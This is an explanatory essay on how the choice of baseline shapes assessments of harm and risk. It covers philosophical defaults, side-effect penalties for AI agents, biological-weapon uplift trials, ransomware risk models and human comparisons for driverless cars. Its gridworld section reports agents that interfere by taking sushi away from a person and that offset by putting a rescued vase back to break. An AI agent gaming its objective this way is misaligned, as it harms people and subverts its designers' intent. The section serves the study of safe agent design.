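The silent alarm does count as harmful if the default is what the patient was owed. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that one person can harm another by denying him what is due to him. Feinberg describes a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. The patient is better off than he was before, and better off than he would have been without treatment. He is worse off only than he would have been with the treatment the doctor had a duty to give.

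Immerman objects that people sometimes have a duty to do harm. For example, a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, and injures the dog. The parent did what duty required, so comparing the act with that duty shows no harm to the dog. People can also fail in a duty without doing harm. Someone who promises to do a favour for his in-laws and falls a little short has broken a promise but has still helped them.

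Using accepted practice as the default raises a similar problem. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor's action is the same as the default, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that an assessor who wants to know what the medicine did should choose no treatment as the default. This reply works only if the assessor has already decided whether to assess the medicine or the doctor's conduct.

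Normal practice also varies from place to place. A diner who leaves no tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Judging an AI system by the standard of a careful human professional also uses normal practice as the default.

### A default level of welfare

Instead of a default action, Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, d, as they did for the two drugs. In their definition, an action x that leads to an outcome o harms a person if two conditions hold:

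- u(o) < d, meaning that the person ends up below the default utility;
- there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x *rather than* x′ caused o *rather than* o′.

The second condition requires contrastive causation, meaning that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′. To test this, we replace x with x′ and see whether o′ follows, holding other facts fixed if necessary, as in cases of pre-emption. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which further requires that if the agent had done x′, with nothing else held fixed, the person would have been no worse off than he actually is.

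In the original golf-club case, the second condition holds because giving Robin the clubs would have made him better off, but the first fails if the default is the utility of having no clubs. Surgery can bring only temporary relief from some diseases, so even a successful operation leaves the patient below a default of good health. The second condition fails here because no alternative would have led to a better outcome, so the surgeon has not harmed the patient.

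Richens and colleagues answer with another golf-club case. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default utility has to be higher than the utility of being robbed. But Alice also left Bob below that level when she could have left him above it, so the definition implies that she harmed him too. Default actions avoid this problem because each person can have a different one. Alice's is to keep her clubs, and Eve's is to leave Bob alone. Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to depend on context, so they could perhaps set one level for Alice and another for Eve. But to choose those levels, they would need to know what each woman was supposed to do.

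Moral judgement can also enter through the causal condition. In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) describe an officer deciding whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the victim dies either way. We readily say that an officer who gives the order caused the death, but hesitate to say so of one who doesn't, although the causal structure is the same.

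### The car and the fence

An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit within eight seconds unless it changes course. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take control after an alert, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt.

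Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. They set the default utility at 1, so Bob's utility of 0.5 is below it. To test for causation, they suppose that his car did not steer into the fence and hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car. Bob would then be uninjured. Steering into the fence therefore caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed Bob.

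On the manufacturer's model, the car did not strictly harm Bob. The only options are steering into the fence and not intervening, and not intervening would have led to the collision. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob's model has a third option, alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, alerting him would have given him a utility of 1, so the car strictly harmed him.

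Subtracting Bob's actual utility from his utility under each candidate default gives the following results. A negative difference counts as zero harm.

| Default | Bob's utility under the default | Harm done by steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|
| The car does nothing | 0 | 0, with a benefit of 0.5 |
| Bob stays as he was before the obstacle appeared | 1 | 0.5 |
| The car follows the manufacturer's design | 0.5 | 0 |
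| The car alerts Bob, as he thinks it should have | 1, if he is right about his driving | 0.5 |

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it, and regard the flexibility of their definition as an advantage because it shows exactly where two parties differ. In their example, a hospital's AI system reads brain scans more accurately than humans overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would probably have happened if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy.

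Whoever applies the definition must also list the available actions, and this list can matter as much as the default. In a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica saves Betty from drowning but breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, Veronica has not harmed her. If a gentler rescue was possible, Veronica may have harmed her, depending on the default. In the fence case, the manufacturer chose the list of options when it designed the car. A court or regulator that accepted this list would reject Bob's complaint without considering it, so it needs the power to add options as well as to set the default.

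### Defaults inside an AI agent

In the late 2010s, AI researchers faced the same choice when they tried to build agents that avoid side effects. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If designers reward it only for crossing a room quickly, it may walk straight through a vase. They can't list everything that it should leave alone, so some researchers proposed a general penalty for changing the world. At each step, the agent would receive

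r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that results, s′_{t+1} is a baseline state, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent goes around the vase, which costs it little time, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

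- The **starting-state baseline** is the state of the environment when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the state that the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The **stepwise-inaction baseline** is the state that the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its most recent action.

They also compared several versions of d. The one they proposed, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

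d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s)}

The sum runs over every state s in the set S of possible states, and R(x; s) is higher the more easily the agent can get from x to s. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and touching the sushi does not get it there any faster. Once the person eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Agents with the starting-state baseline and the relative-reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, a failure Krakovna and colleagues call interference. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible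 behaviour, while agents with either inaction baseline scored close to 1.

In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a side effect. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to break, which is called offsetting. Versions that ignored reversible changes avoided offsetting because they never penalised the agent for moving the vase. The stepwise-inaction baseline prevented it under every version because it penalises each change only once.

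The stepwise baseline has a different weakness. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means crashing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), later gave a more serious example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running over the pedestrian. The designers can add a forecast of delayed effects, so that the agent is penalised for the predicted death when it accelerates. But that penalty applies whether or not the agent later brakes, so it has no incentive to stop at the light.

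Braking at the light and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the effects of an earlier action, but only the braking is desirable. Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by breaking the vase it had rescued. This requires the designer to specify the task well. When a commenter asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen, Vika replied that it describes what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. The disagreement resembles the one between Immerman, who wants a default without moral content, and Raz, who starts from what people are due.

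### Side effects since 2025

The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses it for an agent that compares the expected value of each action with that of doing nothing. The penalty applies only to changes for the worse. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such measures are still limited to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds. They require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which an advanced agent in the open world cannot fully do.

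*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents. One test, ToolEmu, replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions have no consequences. Other researchers have built guards that run alongside an agent, including POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A guard like this uses something close to the earlier state as its default, since reversing an action means restoring what was there before. However, it applies only to the agent's own actions, so it gives the agent no reason to stop other people from changing things.

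Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the absence of the agent as the line between benefit and detriment. Their baseline value, V^∅, is the value that people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this line without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point. The orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, it might mean random blocks where players had built a city. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

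V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅

In their gridworld example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the present state continuing unchanged, and about 3.7 from the improvements that people would make without the agent. An agent that achieved a value of 6 would therefore seem beneficial to an assessor who assumed that things would stay as they were. Compared with a world without the agent, it would be detrimental, about 23 per cent of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

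### What a default has to specify

In the fence case, "the car does nothing" is a stepwise-inaction default, because the comparison begins when the obstacle is eight seconds away and the car is already heading for a collision. If the comparison began when Bob switched the system on, the alternative might be that Bob drove himself and perhaps noticed the stationary car in time. A default must therefore specify when the alternative begins as well as what the agent does in it.

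It must also specify what else can change. Beckers and colleagues found that the car harmed Bob when they held fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car, but they found no strict harm under the manufacturer's model when they let that fact change.

The period over which outcomes are compared matters too. Feinberg discusses a taxi driver who negligently breaks a passenger's leg on the way to the airport. The passenger misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. Until the crash, he is worse off than he would have been with a careful driver, and afterwards he is much better off.

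Anyone who bases the default on accepted practice or on what someone is owed must name the practice or duty and say who decided that it applies. In the fence case, "0.5 units of harm" could then become "0.5 units compared with alerting the driver when the obstacle appeared, with the rest of the traffic free to respond, counted until Bob recovers".

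## The world without AI as the baseline

Questions about AI in general often require a comparison with a world in which nobody has the system, or nobody has any AI of its kind. This is a larger change than in the fence case, where the alternatives were different things that one car could have done. Researchers estimate what would happen in such a world either by running an experiment in which a control group works without AI, or by assuming that rates from before AI came into wide use would have continued.

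Where possible, an experiment that randomly assigns who gets AI is more reliable than a comparison with historical rates, because the past differed from the present in many ways besides its lack of AI. Historical rates can, however, cover events that no researcher could stage, such as attacks by criminals or foreign intelligence services.

### The first uplift trials

Such experiments measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools in the comparison condition. Many concern biological weapons, because governments and developers worry that a language model could give a novice some of the abilities of a trained biologist.

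OpenAI published an early uplift trial in January 2024. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*, half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The trial randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language model GPT-4. Graders scored their answers to a set of planning tasks from 0 to 10. According to *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search in aiding bioweapon development*, students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 higher for completeness than those with only the internet, and experts scored 0.88 and 0.82 higher. The experts had a less restricted version of the model, so their larger gains may be due to that version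 rather than their expertise. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the US research organisation RAND, tested teams instead of individuals. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, teams of three had up to 80 hours to write a plan. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges rated the plans on a nine-point scale, and those written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average.

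Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points to a team that RAND added partway through the study, whose members had a lot of experience with language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than its access to a model. When teams differ this much, a study needs many teams to detect an effect of a fraction of a point, so the RAND result is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

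### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Developers have also run trials before releasing models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe two by Anthropic, which tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Anthropic found notable uplift on a task about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety designation. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies typically tested one model at a time and sometimes had only eight to ten participants. In a group of ten, one person's result changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

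A study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared novices using AI with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI could use several models together. Of the 57 participants, ten had no scientific background and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked in one condition only. All the tasks were written or computer-based problems from eight biology benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy was just over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet.

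The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

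Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. On one of these tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant. This second comparison is less reliable because attendance, unlike access to AI, was not randomly assigned.

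Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore compatible with either a large benefit or a large disadvantage from AI. For a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. The estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

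The two studies from 2026 conflict less than they appear to, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a model on a written test but has to carry out the procedure in a laboratory. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices could not always tell when a model was wrong. Both studies used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case.

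### What the controls are allowed to use

A trial measures what AI adds to whatever the control group already has. In the Scale AI study, novices with AI scored 41.3 per cent on one of the benchmarks, a test of knowledge about human pathogens. Zhang and colleagues also tested experts with the internet but no AI, and models working without a human.

| Who novices with AI are compared with | Score (%) | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
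|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 10.4 | +30.9 | 4.0 |
| Experts with the internet | 31.0 | +10.3 | 1.3 |
| AI models alone, on average | 41.1 | +0.2 | 1.0 |

The first row shows a large uplift. The last row shows that the novices contributed almost nothing to the score, at least on this benchmark. The expert row is harder to interpret because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

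AI did not help the novices on one benchmark, where the controls had better source material than on any other. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main scientific paper on the problem, and the controls scored 58.2 per cent against 53.4 per cent for the group with AI. The researchers suggest that AI helps people find the right source, and that this advantage disappears when people are given the source. Participants were also missing part of the instructions and some models refused to answer, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

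The control groups in both studies could not ask an expert for help. Active Site's participants could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the organisers blocked email and messaging. This baseline suits a scenario in which a novice works alone. Novices with AI would probably show less uplift if they were compared with people who can get help, such as a student who can ask a teacher or a member of an organised group who can ask a colleague.

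If the control group uses an older AI model, the trial measures only what the new model adds beyond the older one. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed with the internet, 12 per cent with last year's model and 17 per cent with this year's. Novices then succeed 3.4 times as often with the new model as with the internet, but only 1.4 times as often as with last year's model.

### Ratios, odds and percentage points

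The choice between a ratio and a difference matters for uplift much as it does for deaths and diseases, but trials of AI often add a third measure, the odds ratio. The odds of success are the number who succeed divided by the number who fail. In Active Site's cell-growing task, 53 people succeeded and 24 failed with AI, while 42 succeeded and 34 failed without it. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. The ratio of the success rates is only about 1.25, and the difference between them is about 14 percentage points.

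Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than the controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so it was roughly three and a half times as high. The two measures are fairly close here because success was rare in both groups. When success is common, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the rates, and readers who mistake it for that ratio will overestimate the uplift.

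The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is limited by how often the controls succeed. In the cell-growing task, 55.3 per cent of controls succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone who used AI had succeeded. On a task at which 5 per cent of controls succeed, the ratio could reach 20. If a company promised stricter safeguards once a model tripled novices' success, results from the cell-growing task could therefore never require it to apply them.

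The difference in percentage points is the measure needed to estimate how many more people could do something dangerous. If 1,000 novices attempted the written problems, a rise of 12 percentage points would mean about 120 more correct answers to each problem. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with appropriate base cases. Such a rule must also specify the measure to give a definite answer.

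### Keeping AI out of the control group

An AI-free control group is hard to build because ordinary search engines now display answers written by AI. Participants who follow instructions to use only the internet can receive help from a language model without looking for it, which researchers call contamination.

The two recent studies tried to keep their control groups from using AI in different ways. Zhang and colleagues told the controls to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written overview. They could monitor AI use on their own platform but could not rule it out elsewhere. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, since they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Hong and colleagues supplied the participants' devices and blocked all known AI tools on them and on the network, including the overviews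 in search results. They also forbade participants to study the tasks at home.

Four of Active Site's 76 controls admitted to breaking the rule against using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. If the controls answered accurately, AI use affected at most about 1.3 per cent of the group's sessions. The true figure may be higher, because some controls may not have admitted to breaking the rule. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion.

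Heavier contamination of the control group could hide much of an effect. Suppose that 5 per cent of people succeed without AI and 17 per cent with it, and that 30 per cent of the controls secretly use it and benefit fully. The control group's success rate is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 17 = 8.6 per cent. The measured difference falls from 12 percentage points to 8.4, and the ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.0. The contamination hides less than a third of the difference but well over half of the relative increase.

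Participants who have AI but don't use it can have a similar effect. In Active Site's trial, participants' use of AI over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text). Such a trial estimates the effect of giving people access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that the heavier users were better at growing cells.

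A firewall can't remove everything that AI has changed. Controls may read web pages that people wrote with AI, and they bring habits and knowledge from having used it before. All participants in Active Site's study, including the controls, had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. This made the groups equally familiar with AI, but it also means that the controls don't represent people in a world without it.

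As more people use AI, an AI-free control group becomes less representative of what they would do without a particular model. If one company withdrew its model, most of its users would switch to another. Comparison with an AI-free group can still show what AI as a whole has added, which is the purpose of the pre-AI baselines in some company policies.

### Waiting lists and active controls

Researchers who keep AI away from the control group still have to decide what its members get instead, which is especially important in trials of treatments. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They randomly assigned about half to use Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among participants with depression,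 scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 6.1 points to the chatbot, although people improved by 2.6 points without it. The remaining 3.5 points are the benefit of getting Therabot now instead of being told to wait. They may include the effects of expecting to improve, receiving attention and having something to do each day, which other activities could also provide. People who know that treatment is coming may also put off looking for help elsewhere. If so, people on the waiting list did worse than they would have done outside the trial, and the comparison overstates the chatbot's benefit.

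An active control group also receives something, such as a leaflet, a different app or sessions with a therapist. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) compared two weeks of using Woebot, an earlier chatbot with scripted replies, to reading an e-book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell among the 34 students assigned to Woebot but not among the 36 assigned to the e-book. Among those who finished the trial, anxiety fell in both groups. If the controls had been on a waiting list instead and their anxiety had not changed, the fall in the Woebot group would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

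A chatbot can be better than a waiting list and still be worse than the care it replaces. If symptom scores fall by 3 points on a waiting list, 6 with a chatbot and 8 with a therapist, the chatbot improves scores by 3 points for a person who would otherwise get nothing, but worsens them by 2 points for a person whose clinic uses it to replace the therapist. To assess harm, a health service therefore needs to know which care its patients would get without the chatbot. Trials that compare chatbots with waiting lists or therapists don't give the background rate of crises among members of the public who use chatbots, because those people chose the product themselves.

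### Historical rates of cyberattack

Researchers can't randomly assign criminals to attack companies with or without AI, so to estimate what AI adds to cybercrime, researchers at SaferAI and elsewhere started from historical rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack.

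One scenario concerns skilled criminal groups that attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The harm is the money that firms lose in a year:

annual loss = number of groups × attacks per group × probability of success × loss per successful attack

For a world without AI, Murray and colleagues assume 10 groups that each make 200 attacks a year. They put the probability of success at 6.4 per cent and the loss per successful attack at about $0.8 million. Multiplying the four numbers gives a baseline of about $102 million a year.

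Each number depends on further choices. The loss per attack consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. Two sources supported the 30 per cent, but a survey found that 56 per cent of victims had paid and got their data back. Using 56 per cent, the baseline would be about $123 million.

Murray and colleagues define a world without AI as one in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test problem in their study. Most of their statistics come from the previous two or three years, which they regard as a time before attackers widely adopted AI. But chatbots were already available for most of that period, and some of the figures for ransoms and recovery costs come from 2025. If AI had already made some attacks more damaging, the baseline is too high and the estimated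 uplift is too low.

Murray and colleagues then estimated the same four factors again, assuming that attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI systems of late 2025. They described those systems by the hardest problems the systems could solve on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For the ransomware scenario, they obtained separate estimates from human experts and from simulated experts, which were copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles. They then drew 100,000 random combinations of the simulated experts' estimates. The most likely annual loss was about $103 million, but 5 per cent of the results were below $8.8 million and 5 per cent were above $1.75 billion.

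The $1 million difference between the baseline of $102 million and the later figure of $103 million is not a valid estimate of what AI adds each year. The baseline is the product of four best guesses, while the later figure is the most likely value in a very lopsided distribution, whose average is much higher. For example, if there is a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $1.75 billion, the most likely loss is $100 million but the average is $265 million. Even if the subtraction were valid, $1 million would be far smaller than the difference of about $20 million that comes from choosing one survey of ransom payments over another.

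To measure uplift, Murray and colleagues divide the average loss with AI by the average loss in the baseline. On this measure, AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The simulated experts expected a lower risk with AI in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by the most capable states. One reason they gave was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent fall in risk came from measuring uncertainty in two different ways. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. When a baseline includes a small chance of very large losses, a narrower range lowers the average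 even if the best guess stays the same.

Other changes in cybercrime can be larger than any effect of AI. One survey reported that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that AI had halved ransoms, which is unlikely. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking experts how AI would change each factor in their models. The models still leave out improvements in defences, including those that use AI. The researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but if defenders catch up, the models will overstate the added risk.

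For a kind of attack that has never happened, the historical rate is zero and the uplift ratio is undefined, so experts have to estimate the total risk directly.

### What the experts supply

These models use expert judgement to fill gaps in the baseline, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep attacks secret. They also rely entirely on expert judgement to estimate the effect of AI, since no data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks.

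For the small-firm ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers asked them to suppose that a given problem was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and then to estimate factors such as how many groups would attack or how likely those groups would be to succeed. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues relied on the simulated experts.

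The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the AI system in the question became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower.

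One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. They raised one estimate from 50 to 85 per cent and another from 70 to 90, and cut a third from 90 to 25. The reviewer objected to all three. He thought the first was probably a little high, suggesting 60 per cent instead, and thought the second was a little high too. On the third, he did not expect that step to be much of an obstacle to an attacker.

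This is encouraging, but it was a test of one person, who knew in advance that some of the values might be false. He noticed the direction of each error more clearly than its size. Murray and colleagues give his comments on the three altered estimates but not on the other nine, so it is unclear how often he would also have objected to a genuine one. They also altered only baseline values, which a reviewer can judge from experience of past attacks. No reviewer has comparable experience of attackers with unrestricted access to AI.

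## People as the baseline: average, competent and expert

Many AI systems do work that people already do, such as driving a car or reading a medical scan. An assessor can compare such a system with a person doing the same job, but has to decide whether that person should be average, competent or expert.

Suppose an AI system misses 8 of every 100 tumours. The average radiologist, including those who are tired or badly trained, misses 10. A competent one who takes proper care misses 7, and the best in the country misses 3. The system is better than the average, a little worse than the competent standard and much worse than the best expert. If the hospital uses the system only to advise its radiologists, the baseline is the same radiologist working without it. A radiologist who misses 6 tumours alone and 5 with the system's advice does better with it, even though the system alone misses more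 than she does.

These baselines suit different decisions. Comparing a system with the average radiologist shows how the number of missed tumours would change if it replaced radiologists at random. Whether the system meets the competent standard is closer to what a licensing body wants to know. A comparison with the best expert shows whether the system can do something no human can, which matters most when the ability is dangerous.

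### Testing people

Public records of human error are rare, so researchers usually have to recruit and test people. Wei and colleagues called for more rigour in these tests. Rigour matters because almost every choice the researchers make can change the score.

Students and online crowd workers are easy to recruit, but they may represent neither the public nor the profession. People who earn the same fee whatever they score have little reason to try hard, and a careless group makes the AI system look better. A group that lacks time or tools has the same effect. Lawyers tested without a legal database, for example, are not working as they normally would. As with the control groups in uplift trials, the score measures how people perform under particular conditions.

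Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 7 out of 10 people answer a question correctly, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. With 70 out of 100, it runs from about 60 to 79 per cent. If an expert baseline is the highest score in the group, it also depends on the group's size, because the best of 100 people will usually beat the best of 10 from the same profession.

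The way researchers combine people's answers can also change whether an AI system does better or worse than the human baseline. If five people are each right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and they make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. An AI system that scores 80 per cent is better than the average member of this group but worse than the group's majority vote.

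Readers often can't tell which of these choices researchers made. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. Others may have set a time limit without reporting it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025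 with this standard and found noticeable differences.

### Crashes per mile

Human drivers are much easier to study because governments record their crashes and estimate how far they drive. The crash rate of a group of vehicles is the number involved in crashes divided by the miles they travel.

Analysts can get even this simple fraction wrong. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the driverless taxi company's safety data page, warns against confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

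The two groups also need to drive on similar roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines a manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars had a 43 per cent lower crash rate than its less automated ones. Adjusting for road type reduced the difference to 10 per cent.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They left out interstates and freeways for both groups, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. They could not match speed limits or times of day, because the mileage data are not broken down by either. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, so the two groups probably still drove on rather different streets.

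Crashes are harder to match by severity than by location, because human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of crashes that cause injuries are not reported to police. Driverless car companies had to report even very minor contact until the rules changed in 2025. A raw comparison would therefore count minor crashes involving driverless cars but miss many similar ones between human drivers, such as a dented door that the two drivers settled privately.

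Researchers can correct for under-reporting on either side of the comparison, and Waymo does so by raising the human crash rate. A national estimate suggests that police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which makes it about 1.47 times as high. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city.

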